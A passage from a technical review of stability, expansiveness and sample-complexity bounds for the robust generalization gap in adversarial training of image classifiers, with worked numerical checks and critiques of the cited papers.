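Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the bound to a network of K agents, computers that each hold N examples and repeatedly average their parameters with their neighbours. For convex losses they obtain:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ 2L(εL_z + L/(KN)) Σα

Adding agents shrinks the ordinary term but not the budget term, just as adding examples does for a single computer.

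The theory was tested on logistic regression, with ten agents each holding ten artificial examples of 200 features. This setting meets the theory's assumptions much better than image classification does, because the loss is convex and a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. The gap grew with both the budget and the number of steps. It was also smaller when every agent communicated with all the others than when each trained alone. The bound doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't depend on how the agents are connected. With only 100 examples in 200 dimensions, however, a shortage of data could also explain why the gap grows with ε.

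Another line of work could replace worst-case constants with computed ranges. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) builds on algorithmic stability and discusses Abstract Gradient Training, a method that carries guaranteed ranges for samples and gradients through a network during training. Researchers have used it to limit the damage an adversary can do by altering training data. Computing similar ranges for two adversarial training runs that differ in one example could show how far the runs can diverge, without assuming a single L_z for all parameters and images.

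## What the Hessian constant adds

The bounds of Xiao and colleagues contain L_z but not H_z. H_z appears in the work of Wang and colleagues, who average over the data distribution instead of allowing for the worst possible dataset. In their bound for non-convex losses, H_z can make two training runs separate faster. But the bound holds only for very small step sizes, where the extra separation is slight.

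### Stability on average

The definition comes from *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017), a study of ordinary training. Draw a training set S and one more example z from the data distribution, and let S^i be S with z in place of its i-th example. Training is on-average stable with level u if, for every i:

E[h(A(S), z) − h(A(S^i), z)] ≤ u

The expectation is now over S and z as well as the randomness of training, so unlikely datasets contribute little to it. The expected gap is still at most u, because the proof for uniform stability uses the inequality only on average.

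A bound on u can now contain quantities that depend on the data and on the initial parameters θ₀:

- the gradient variance σ², which limits the average squared distance between the gradient on one example and the gradient of R_D
- the initial excess risk r₀ = R_D(θ₀) − R_D(θ_D)
- the initial curvature, the average norm of the Hessian of h at θ₀

If the starting point θ₀ minimizes R_D and the gradients have no variance, SGD never moves, and Kuzborskij and Lampert's convex bound is zero. A uniform bound cannot reflect this because it must also hold for datasets for which θ₀ is a bad starting point.

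Using an on-average definition does not by itself make the result depend on the data. Hosseini and colleagues also use one, but they then bound every gradient by its worst case, so their result contains only L and L_z.

### The convex bound

Theorem 9 of Wang and colleagues applies to convex losses, a single pass through the training set and step sizes of at most 1/L_θ:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2σ/n) Σα + (4L/n) √(Σα) √(r₀ + ηLΣα + L_θσ²Σα²/2)

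Here Σα² is the sum of the squared step sizes, and η is 2εL_z as before. The proof differs from the uniform one only at the differing example, where Wang and colleagues use the average length of the gradient instead of letting each run move by αL. This average is at most σ plus the length of the gradient of R_D. The gradient of R_D cannot stay long throughout training, because long gradients would lower the risk by more than r₀.

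Shared examples can still move the runs apart by up to αη, so the budget term LηΣα is the same as in the uniform bound. H_z does not appear. Only the terms divided by n have improved, and those were already small. For one pass over 50,000 examples with a step size of 0.01, a budget of 2/255, r₀ = 2.3 and L = L_z = L_θ = 1, the uniform bound is 7.86. Theorem 9 gives 7.85 if the gradients have no variance and 7.87 if σ equals L, its largest possible value.

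### The growth rate γ

For non-convex losses, steps on a shared example can also multiply the distance δ between the runs. H_z affects this multiplication. The gradients of the two runs differ by δ times, at most, the norm of the average Hessian of h along the line between them. Wang and colleagues compare that Hessian with the one at θ₀. By their Hessian lemma, the two differ by at most 2εH_z plus H_θ times the distance from θ₀. A step of size α therefore multiplies δ by at most 1 + αξ, where:

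ξ = initial curvature + 2εH_z + H_θ × (average distance of the two runs from θ₀)

The smoothness of l gives a second estimate, under which the step multiplies δ by at most 1 + αL_θ and adds αη. The proof uses whichever rate is smaller. The growth rate γ is the resulting bound on the average rate, so it can never exceed L_θ. Up to constant and logarithmic factors:

γ = min{L_θ, initial curvature + 2εH_z + H_θ(√(cr₀) + cσ + c√(ηL))}

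The last bracket limits how far the parameters travel when step t has size c/t. Theorem 12 then states, for one pass with these step sizes:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/n) (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1+q)) (RT)^(q/(1+q))

R is the expected adversarial loss of the trained network on a fresh example. The theorem as printed has q = cγ, but the proof in the appendix arrives at q = 2cγ. The factor of 2 arises because growth compounds at a rate that varies with the data, and the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. A concentration inequality covers the difference by doubling the exponent, on condition that c is small:

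c ≤ min{1/L_θ, 1/(4L_θ ln T), 1/(8(L_θ ln T)²)}

### How much H_z can change the bound

Wang and colleagues explain that H_z and L_z both amplify the effect of ε, but the condition on c allows H_z to amplify it only slightly. A difference between the runs that arises at step t grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^(2cγ) by the end of training. Since γ is at most L_θ and c is at most 1/(4L_θ ln T), this factor cannot exceed e^(1/2), or about 1.65, however large H_z is.

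The third limit on c is usually stricter. With L_θ = 1 and T = 50,000, it allows c = 0.00107. The factor then reaches at most 1.02, and only for differences introduced at the first step. Over the whole run, raising γ from zero to its cap increases the total separation by 1.2 percent. The largest possible increase is about 30 percent, which for this T requires an L_θ of about 0.05.

The formula in Theorem 12 hides this, because it moves in the wrong direction. Before the last steps of the proof, the bound on the separation contains the sum of (T/t)^q/t over the steps from t₀ to T. With s = t₀ − 1, comparing the sum with an integral gives:

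sum ≤ ((T/s)^q − 1)/q

Wang and colleagues drop the −1, which amounts to extending the sum to infinity. This makes little difference when q is large, but when q is small it changes the expression above from close to ln(T/s) to close to 1/q. In the example, ln T is about 11 and 1/q is at least 468. A smaller γ makes 1/q even larger, so the final bound rises as the runs become more stable.

The table compares the formula, using the appendix's exponent, with the sum computed directly from the first step. It uses n = T = 50,000, a budget of 2/255, R = 2.3, L = L_z = L_θ = 1 and the largest permitted c.

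| γ | Formula in Theorem 12 | Sum evaluated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.000191 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.000192 |
| 1 | 0.0081 | 0.000194 |

More generally, the formula falls as γ rises whenever 1 + 1/q exceeds ln(RT/a), where a = 2cL² + ncηL. The permitted step sizes keep 1/q at 2 ln T or more, so the condition fails only if a is smaller than about R/(2.7T). In the example, a is 0.84 and that threshold is 0.00002. The misprinted exponent therefore does no harm here, since halving q only makes the bound looser. Wang and colleagues claim that their bound is no worse than the uniform one, which has L_θ in place of γ. This is reasonable for the recursion, up to the factor of 2, but in this range the formula gets about ten times worse when γ is a tenth of L_θ.

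In the range where Theorem 12 holds, L_z accounts for nearly all of the amplification. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 multiplies the directly evaluated sum by almost exactly 4 through η = 2εL_z, whatever the value of γ.

Step sizes in that range leave the network practically untrained. In the example they add up to 0.012, so with L = 1 the loss on any data point can change by at most 0.012 over the whole run. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated L_θ at about 1,692 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, which would make the permitted steps smaller still. In their comparison, the data-dependent bound was roughly ten times tighter than the uniform one, but they used c = 0.001. That exceeds both limits in their theorem, 1/L_θ (about 0.0006) and a second limit that would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps, so their plotted curves are not guaranteed bounds.

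With larger steps, early differences could compound much more, and H_z might well matter. Theorem 12 does not cover that case. Wang and colleagues also give a version for several passes through the data, in which L_θ replaces γ and H_z drops out, but it does not cover larger steps either. Their experiments ran for 50 to 200 passes.

### Kinks again

The argument for γ integrates the Hessian of h along the line between the two runs, so it misses the jumps in the gradient at kinks. There is also some tension inside the proof. The estimate with ξ multiplies δ but adds nothing to it. If h really had no kinks, that estimate would be enough, the term αη would be unnecessary, and the budget would act only through the growth rate. If h does have kinks, the estimate with ξ is unavailable and only the one with L_θ and η remains, which does not contain H_z. (The surviving budget term does not shrink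 as n grows, an objection that Tian and Mao (2025) raise in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*.)

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a Hessian computed with the worst input held fixed is least reliable in the directions of highest curvature, which should dominate γ. They moved the parameters of trained CIFAR-10 networks a short way in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at each end. The perturbations were nearly the same along random directions but much less alike along the direction of highest curvature.

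### Curvature and the measured gap

Curvature tends to rise with the budget. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found that the three largest eigenvalues of the Hessian grew almost linearly with ε. This growth is consistent with a term such as 2εH_z, but the Hessian they derive for an L2 budget consists entirely of a different term, the curvature from the worst input moving as w turns, which the Hessian lemma of Wang and colleagues leaves out. The derivation also assumes that the gradient vanishes on each image separately, which is possible only if every image has length exactly ε, so the measured eigenvalues are better evidence than the theorem.

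The same experiment produced almost no gap. Under L2 budgets from 0 to 1, robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy stayed between −0.16 and 0 points. Under the L-infinity norm, this difference went from −0.02 points at zero budget to −1.24 at 76.5/255. Yamada and colleagues point out that its absolute value grows, but a negative gap means the classifier did better on test images, which they attribute to early stopping. So curvature can rise steadily with ε without any failure to generalize.

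With ResNet-18, the loss surface became sharper as the perturbation budget grew, and the robust generalization gap widened as follows (accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points).

| Budget | CIFAR-10 robust training | CIFAR-10 gap | SVHN robust training | SVHN gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 5.1 | 100.0 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 | 81.9 | 12.2 | 83.5 | 10.0 |
| 8/255 | 63.8 | 12.8 | 71.0 | 19.1 |
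| 12/255 | 50.8 | 14.1 | 64.6 | 27.7 |
| 16/255 | 47.6 | 22.0 | 60.9 | 31.3 |

The gap was still growing at 16/255, even though the networks fitted only about half to three fifths of their attacked training images at that budget. On CIFAR-10, the gap barely changed between 4/255 and 12/255. Because ε changed both the curvature and the difficulty of the task, the figures don't show how much each affected the gap. They also measure curvature after training, whereas γ contains the curvature at the start of training.

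### Altered data at a fixed budget

Wang and colleagues kept the training budget at 4/255 and tested five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 images, each limited to 8/255. The noise comes from research on data poisoning. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated by Non-Robust Features?*, Tao (2022) defines a stability attack as a slight change to the training data that keeps adversarial training from producing a robust classifier.

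| Noise | How it changes an image |
|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | Lowers the loss of a network trained together with the noise |
| Robust error-minimizing | Does the same, but for the loss under a further attack of up to 2/255 |
| Hypocritical | Lowers the loss of a network adversarially trained for 10 epochs at 2/255 |
| Adversarial | Pushes an ordinary network towards a fixed wrong class |
| Class-wise random | Adds one random pattern to all images of a class |

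Wang and colleagues altered both the training and test sets so that they came from the same new distribution, whereas a real poisoner would alter only the training set. Only the two error-minimizing noises and the hypocritical noise narrowed the gap.

This is good evidence that the gap depends on more than the budget, the network and the length of training. Wang and colleagues prove that such alterations leave the uniform bounds unchanged, because their worst-case constants already cover every possible image. The bounds must therefore miss something that affects the gap.

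The new bounds depend on the data, but apparently far too weakly to account for a visible change in the gap. Altering the data can change σ, r₀, the initial curvature and the final risk R. In the convex example, the terms containing σ or r₀ together make up about 0.3 percent of the bound. In Theorem 12, a tenfold drop in R lowers the bound by about 0.5 percent with the constants used above, and by at most about 10 percent for any permitted step size with T = 50,000. A lower initial curvature would reduce γ, which increases the value of the formula.

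A simpler explanation is that a classifier could learn the patterns these noises add and find them again in the test images, which would narrow the gap however smooth the loss is. The patterns correlate with the label, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can undo at most half of a change of 8/255. Wang and colleagues also generated all the noises except the random one using networks trained on the training and test images together.

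On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical noise narrowed the gap but also lowered robust test accuracy, a result that neither explanation easily fits. If that accuracy was measured on the altered images, as the plot's caption indicates, robust training accuracy must have fallen even further, and the gap shrank because the training images became harder to fit. If it was measured on clean images, the drop is what a stability attack is meant to cause.

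The experiments do not test H_z. With ε fixed at 4/255, the term 2εH_z could have changed only through H_z, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. H_z is a worst case over all images, so altering the data does not change it. But how fast the Hessian changes around the images actually used could have gone up or down. One could test this by comparing the Hessian at each clean image with the Hessian at its attacked copy, on altered and unaltered data, and checking whether the difference shrinks along with the gap.

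## Objections from sample size and from the attack itself

Tian and Mao raise two objections to the stability-based explanation. Its budget term, 2εL_zL times the sum of the step sizes, does not shrink as the number of training examples n grows, although extra data narrows the gap in practice. The term is also the same for every attack that stays within the budget, although the choice of attack affects the gap. Tian and Mao propose a bound based on how sensitive the attack is to the network's parameters.

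### A term that does not shrink with n

The budget term even grows with n if researchers fix the number of epochs, as they usually do. With ten times as many images, training takes ten times as many steps, so the sum of the step sizes is ten times as large. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example at a budget of 2/255, the convex bound would rise from about 12 to about 123.

For a fixed number of steps T, however, the true gap has to vanish. The observation by Hardt and colleagues used above is enough to show this: the two runs stay identical unless they meet the differing example, which has a probability of at most T/n. If the loss never exceeds B, it follows that:

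expected robust generalization gap ≤ BT/n

This holds for every budget and every attack. It is useless after one epoch, when T reaches n, but it shows that the constant term can be an artefact of the proof. In their later paper on uniformly stable algorithms, Xiao and colleagues take the term more literally and infer that robust test error would increase with T even with infinitely many training examples. But with infinitely many examples, the gap would be zero for any finite T.

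Wang and colleagues appear to avoid the problem in Theorem 12. For a single pass, with T close to n, they state that their bound shrinks like n^(−1/(1+q)), where q is the small exponent in that theorem. This is true only at zero budget. When η is positive, the term ncηL comes to dominate 2cL², and the powers of n cancel:

(1/n) · n^(1/(1+q)) · n^(q/(1+q)) = 1

With the constants used for Theorem 12 above and γ = 1, increasing the training set from 50,000 to 5 million examples lowers the bound only from 0.0081 to 0.0080. At zero budget, the same increase lowers it by a factor of about 100. Directly evaluating the sum in the proof gives a decline from 0.00019 to 0.00013, but only because the theorem permits smaller steps in longer runs.

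### Training algorithms without the budget term

Xiao and colleagues accept that the budget term is a problem and change the training algorithm to remove it. They associate this term with robust overfitting, and they associate the ordinary term, which shrinks as the sample size n grows, with a shortage of data. Their algorithm, ME-SGD, keeps two copies of the parameters, w and u.

1. Hold u fixed and run SGD on h(w, z) + (p/2)‖w − u‖², which penalizes w for moving away from u.
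2. Move u part of the way towards w.
3. Repeat.

If p is large enough, the penalty outweighs any downward curvature of the loss, and the problem in step 1 becomes strongly convex. For a convex loss, replacing one example then moves the exact minimizer by at most 2L/(np), whether or not h has kinks. Let e be the distance by which SGD misses that minimizer, and let α now be the step size for u. The bound is:

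expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(2L/n + 2pe) Σα

The budget no longer appears explicitly, but it could still have an effect through e, since kinks make it harder for SGD to settle. The theory requires on the order of n² steps to make e small enough, as many as the schedule that Xing and colleagues called impractical. A second theorem covers losses with bounded downward curvature, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between this assumption and deep networks.

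With the algorithm, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training in tests at 8/255 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the reported robust test accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent. TRADES is an alternative training loss that penalizes changes in the network's output under attack.

| Training loss | SGD | SGD, extra data | ME-SGD | ME-SGD, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
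| Adversarial loss | 50.80 | 58.41 | 51.66 | 59.14 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 | 55.23 | 62.76 |

ME-SGD adds less than one point with the adversarial loss and about 3.3 points with TRADES, and each gain is almost the same with and without extra data. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for two separate terms in the bound. The support is weak, because the gains from many unrelated improvements would also add together.

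Ordinary weight averaging is a better comparison. It is the limit of ME-SGD as p goes to zero. Xiao and colleagues report that it reaches comparable robust accuracy, although their theory does not guarantee that it is uniformly stable, so the benefit may come from averaging. They also trained only at 8/255, so it is unknown whether the gap under ME-SGD stops growing with the budget.

In their toy experiment, they fitted a point w to between 10 and 100,000 samples from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, using the sum of absolute differences as the loss. They report that the gap under SGD did not approach zero as n grew. This is puzzling, because with 100,000 samples the average training loss is within a few hundredths of its expected value at every w in a moderate range, so any algorithm that stays in that range has almost no gap. The plot may instead show excess risk, which SGD with a constant step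 size would not eliminate.

### Expansiveness

Tian and Mao keep ordinary SGD and look more closely at the attack. They describe an attack as a map π that takes an example z and the parameters θ and returns a perturbed image. Evaluation may use a different map, J. Exact attacks, PGD and no attack at all are special cases. The expansiveness of π at scale r is:

ω_r(π) = largest ‖π(z; θ₁) − π(z; θ₂)‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, over all z and all θ₁, θ₂ more than r apart

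At r = 0, ω_r(π) is the Lipschitz constant of the attack with respect to the parameters. It is infinite if the attack can change discontinuously, as in the logistic regression example, where the worst input moves by 2ε when the weight passes zero. For r > 0, ω_r(π) is always finite. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, two perturbed copies of an image with d colour values are at most 2ε√d apart in the L2 norm, so ω_r(π) is at most 2ε√d/r.

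The proof follows two training runs, as before. On a shared example, the earlier analysis allowed the attacked images to be 2ε apart even if the runs had barely separated. Tian and Mao limit that distance to ω_r(π) times the distance between the runs. A shared example can then widen an existing separation but cannot start one. Only the differing example can do that, so the whole bound is divided by n. For step sizes of at most 1/L_θ, the expected distance between the runs is at most:

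D = (2L/(nL_θ)) Σ (2 + ω_r(π)L_z/L_θ)^t, summed over t = 0, …, T

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the image, measured in the L2 norm, and P_s the probability that the runs end less than s apart. The bound on the gap is:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ (L + Kω_s(J))D + 2ε√d K P_s

The last term is needed because ω_s does not cover parameters closer than s. If J has a finite Lipschitz constant, one can remove the last term by setting s = 0. The rest then shrinks as 1/n for a fixed number of steps, provided ω_r(π) does not grow with n.

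That proviso matters for discontinuous attacks. Tian and Mao define r as the smallest non-zero distance between the two runs during training. r depends on the datasets and can be very small if the differing examples are nearly identical, which would make ω_r(π) very large.

They also describe a second way to get a vanishing bound when the squared distance between the runs shrinks quickly with n. It requires a positive threshold s equal to the average distance minus a margin. But under their assumptions, the margin eventually exceeds the average distance, so s becomes negative and the argument fails.

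For non-convex losses, D is far too large to be informative. The terms in the sum at least double with each step, so with L = L_θ = 1 and 50,000 examples, D is about 84 after 20 steps. Counting how often the runs use the example that differs between their datasets gives a bound of 2LT²/(nL_θ), which is 0.016 for the same values. This simpler bound is smaller for every T and does not involve expansiveness. The version of D for convex losses, which has 1 in place of 2, is more useful. If the attack does not depend on the parameters, this version gives essentially the result of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training.

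### The sign function

PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign jumps when the gradient passes zero. Suppose the attack instead passes the gradient through a function G with Lipschitz constant a. With k steps of size λ, Tian and Mao show that:

ω_0(π) ≤ λaL_z Σ (1 + λaM)^i, summed over i = 0, …, k − 1

where M limits how fast the image gradient changes with the image. They use a separate constant in place of L_z, but for a twice continuously differentiable loss the two are equal in the L2 norm, because the same mixed derivative describes both how the parameter gradient changes with the image and how the image gradient changes with the parameters. Expansiveness is therefore not a complete alternative to the smoothness account, since a smaller L_z lowers this bound too.

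The sign function has no finite a. If the evaluation uses sign-PGD, the bound on the gap approaches a constant of order ε√d as n grows. The limit is 2ε√d K times one minus the ratio of the expected distance between the runs to the maximum distance. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2ε√d is about 3.5.

Strangely, this limit increases as training becomes more stable. Tian and Mao interpret this as a tension between stability and the combination of budget and image dimension. A simpler explanation is that P_s includes runs that end with exactly the same parameters. Two such runs have the same loss on every example, yet the bound assigns them the full 2ε√d K. If these runs are excluded, the remaining probability is at most T/n, so for a fixed number of steps this term also vanishes as n grows. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, acknowledges that the constant does not prove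 that a gap remains.

### Experiments with gentler attacks

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Tian and Mao trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps. They replaced the sign of each gradient value x with tanh(γx), where γ now sets the steepness. At γ = 100,000, tanh(γx) is practically the sign function, while at small γ it is smooth and nearly proportional to the gradient.

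Smaller values of γ gave smaller gaps, whether the test used clean images, the training attack or sign-PGD. At γ = 100,000, test error under the training attack began to rise after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, but at γ = 10 it did not. Training on the raw gradient, without sign or tanh, kept the gap small throughout on CIFAR-10.

They also tried a family of steepest-ascent steps, each of which raises a linear approximation of the loss as much as possible within a small L_p ball. At p = ∞ this is the usual sign step, at p = 2 it is a fixed-length step along the gradient, and at p = 1 it changes only the colour value with the steepest slope. The gap tended to grow with p, and on CIFAR-10 it exceeded 30 percentage points for nearly all values of p from 1.3 upwards. Test error rose late in training at p = 2 and p = 6, but not at p = 1.

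The networks with smaller gaps, trained on the weaker attacks, remained vulnerable to sign-PGD even on their training images. That vulnerability alone limits the gap under sign-PGD.

The gentler attacks also use less of the budget. If a sign attack at 8/255 raises a nearly linear loss by 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the average slope per colour value is 1/(3,072 × 8/255), or about 0.01. Ten raw-gradient steps of size 2/255 would move a value with that slope by about 0.2/255, one fortieth of the budget. With tanh at γ = 10, the value would move by about 2/255, and at γ = 100 it would reach the full 8/255 within six steps. Lowering γ therefore resembles lowering ε, which would narrow the gap whichever explanation of it is correct.

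The steepest-ascent family has a similar problem, even though Tian and Mao adjusted the step lengths to give all the L_p balls the same volume. At p = 1, ten steps can change at most ten of the 3,072 colour values. Tian and Mao attribute the larger gaps at higher p to rising expansiveness, because a lower bound on the step's Lipschitz constant increases with p. But the step at p = 1 is also discontinuous where two colour values tie for the steepest slope, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite too. The portion of the image that the attack can change, however, clearly increases with p.

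Separating expansiveness from strength would require attacks that raise the training loss equally but differ in how much their perturbations change when the model's parameters change. All these experiments used ε = 8/255, so they also can't show whether expansiveness explains why the gap grows with ε.

### Distributions that the attack creates

In their earlier paper, *On robust overfitting* (2023), Tian and Mao asked whether adversarial training produces images that are harder to learn from. They saved a network at several points during adversarial training and used each saved copy to attack all the training and test images. They then used ordinary training to train a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, and tested it on the attacked test images.

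On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6 percent with the attack from epoch 80 and 23.89 percent with the attack from epoch 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19 to 48.99 percent. Robust overfitting began over the same period on both datasets. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) reduced both the robust generalization gap and the new network's error.

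The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 training curves, Tian reports errors of 4.13 percent on clean images, 6.06 percent with an attack on an untrained network, 11.38 percent with the attack from epoch 80, and 24.89 percent with the attack from epoch 200.

Tian and Mao conclude that the distribution of attacked images becomes harder to learn. This assumes that the attacked training and test images come from the same distribution. But the saved network was trained only on the training images, so its attacks may affect the two sets differently, especially once it has memorized the training set. That mismatch could raise the new network's error. Attacking images that the saved network was not trained on, and splitting those into new training and test sets, would remove the problem.

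Their explanation centres on local dispersion, which measures how much the attack spreads out slightly different versions of the same image. If u and v are two independent random perturbations of an image x, and π(x) is the attacked image for fixed parameters, then:

local dispersion = average of ‖π(x + u) − π(x + v)‖²

Expansiveness describes how the attack responds to changes in the parameters, whereas local dispersion describes how it responds to changes in the image. As dispersion rose during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the perturbations became smaller but pointed in more varied directions. Tian and Mao suggest that the boundary between classes becomes more complicated as the network memorizes attacked images. For a linear classifier with two classes, by contrast, the attack pushes all images of a class in the same direction.

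They also prove a bound on the new network's gap that increases with dispersion and shrinks as 1/√n. With K as the Lipschitz constant of the new network's loss, its two relevant terms are:

(2K/√n)(√(average local dispersion) + ε√d)

In Tian's plots for the smallest random perturbations, average dispersion on CIFAR-10 stays between about 0.12 and 0.22, so its square root rises by at most about 0.12, while ε√d is fixed at 1.74. The sum of the two increases by no more than 6 percent, far too little to explain an error that more than doubles. Dispersion may still be a useful indicator of overfitting, but the theorem gives little reason to treat it as the cause.

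### What an upper bound can explain

The bounds with and without a 1/n factor are compatible, because an upper bound only rules out larger gaps. If one valid bound stays constant as n grows and another goes to zero, the gap goes to zero. Likewise, an upper bound can rise with ε even if the gap does not.

Tian and Mao say the main limitation of their work is that upper bounds can guarantee good performance but may be inadequate for explaining poor generalization. They still believe their experiments support their explanation. The smoothness account also needs experimental support, because its upper bounds cannot show that a large L_z must produce a large gap.

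Xing and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues in their earlier paper, prove lower bounds only on the distance between two training runs on specially constructed problems. A lower bound on the robust generalization gap itself, for realistic data and networks, would be much stronger evidence.

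## Larger budgets need more data and more complex classifiers

The robust generalization gap can also grow with ε for reasons that do not involve L_z or H_z. In a simple model of two Gaussian classes, the number of training examples needed for robust classification grows roughly with ε². Classifier complexity may also matter, because a network may need far more parameters to be robust on new images than to memorize its training images robustly.

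### The Gaussian model

In the main model of Schmidt and colleagues, each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus noise. The unknown vector θ has d entries and length √d, so its entries are typically of size 1. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, a single coordinate gives very little information about the label, but all d together determine it almost perfectly.

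A simple way to learn is to multiply each training input by its label and average the results:

ŵ = average of y_i x_i

The classifier labels a new input x by the sign of ŵ·x. One training example is enough for a clean error of 1 percent.

As in logistic regression, an L-infinity attack lowers the margin by ε‖ŵ‖₁. The margin on a new example is about d. The noise that remains in ŵ adds nothing to this margin on average, but it does make the weights larger. If the entries of θ are themselves drawn from a standard Gaussian, ‖ŵ‖₁ is about 0.8d√(1 + σ²/n). The typical margin therefore survives the attack only if:

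0.8ε√(1 + σ²/n) < 1

For small ε, this requires n to exceed about 0.64ε²σ². When σ² is proportional to √d, the requirement grows like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1 percent. Below that range, a single example is enough.

The table shows the requirement for d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, with the noise set so that a classifier trained on one example has a clean error of 1 percent. It also shows the robust test error of a classifier that averages five examples.

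| Budget ε | Examples needed for 1 percent robust test error | Robust test error with five examples (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 98 |

With five examples, robust training error is zero at all of these budgets, so the last column is also the robust generalization gap. Each training example's own noise is part of ŵ, which gives that example an extra margin of about σ²d/n, nearly five times the margin on a new example. An attack can therefore overcome the margin on new examples at a much smaller budget than it needs for training examples. The gap grows from 0 to 98 points even though the classifier is the same at every budget and is learned without gradients.

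### Why no algorithm does much better

Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50 percent, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

The proof draws θ at random and considers the best possible estimate of θ from the training data. The attacker subtracts this estimate from new inputs of the positive class and adds it to those of the negative class. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack is allowed as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. With more data, the entries grow from nearly zero towards those of θ, until one exceeds ε and the attack is no longer allowed. The factor log d arises because even the largest of the d entries must stay within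 ε.

The lower bound describes how the data requirement scales in very high dimensions, and it is weak at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With the numbers used in the table, it rules out learning from a single example only once the budget reaches about 0.75. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many more images CIFAR-10 would need. If the ε² rule carried over to photographs, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 would take 16 times as many images to reach the same robust accuracy. Training on subsets whose size grows with ε² would test this.

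Yu and colleagues found that most of the clean error of adversarially trained networks was bias. A shortage of data alone doesn't explain this well, because more data usually helps by reducing variance.

### Binary data and smaller training sets

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues resembles MNIST. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One training example is again enough for a clean error of 1 percent. A linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples to be robust, and cannot be robust for budgets above 3τ. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, one example is enough for robustness at any budget below 1. The amount of data needed for a given budget therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the data distribution.

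Networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. This comparison used the best result over several training budgets and network sizes for each subset size and test budget. SVHN was the most informative dataset because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These experiments measure test accuracy, not the gap, but they are the most direct evidence that data limits robustness on real images.

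### Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers

A different approach bounds the gap for every classifier of a given type at once. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions F can match random signs. If s₁, …, s_n are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, then:

complexity of F = (1/n) E[max over f in F of Σ s_i f(z_i)]

A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit accidents of the training set. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies:

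test loss − training loss ≤ 2B × (complexity of the losses) + 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Using the adversarial loss turns this into a bound on the robust generalization gap. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out the effect of the budget for linear classifiers whose weights have an L_p norm of at most W. The attack increases the complexity of the margins by at most:

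εW d^(1/q)/√n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

This term comes from the ε‖w‖₁ that the attack subtracts from every margin. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and a limit of W on the L_p norm allows ‖w‖₁ to be as large as Wd^(1/q). This maximum is W√d for the usual L2 limit and W, regardless of dimension, for an L1 limit.

The bound is tight up to a constant factor, and Yin and colleagues show that an attack never lowers the complexity. In their experiments with 1,000 MNIST training images, a penalty on the L1 norm reduced the robust generalization error, and higher-dimensional inputs led to larger gaps. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to all L_p attacks and determines exactly when a dimension-dependent term appears. For example, an L2 attack subtracts only ε‖w‖₂, so an L2 limit on the weights is enough to avoid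 the dimension-dependent term.

This is a direct reason for the gap to grow with ε, and the effect shrinks as n grows, unlike the budget term in the stability bounds.

### A bound for deep networks

For deep networks, the inputs that maximize the loss depend on the weights in a complicated way. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, nevertheless obtained a bound that nearly matches the best one known for ordinary training. Let X be the length of the longest training image. For L-infinity attacks, the part of the bound that depends on the budget has the form:

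C(X + ε√d)/√n

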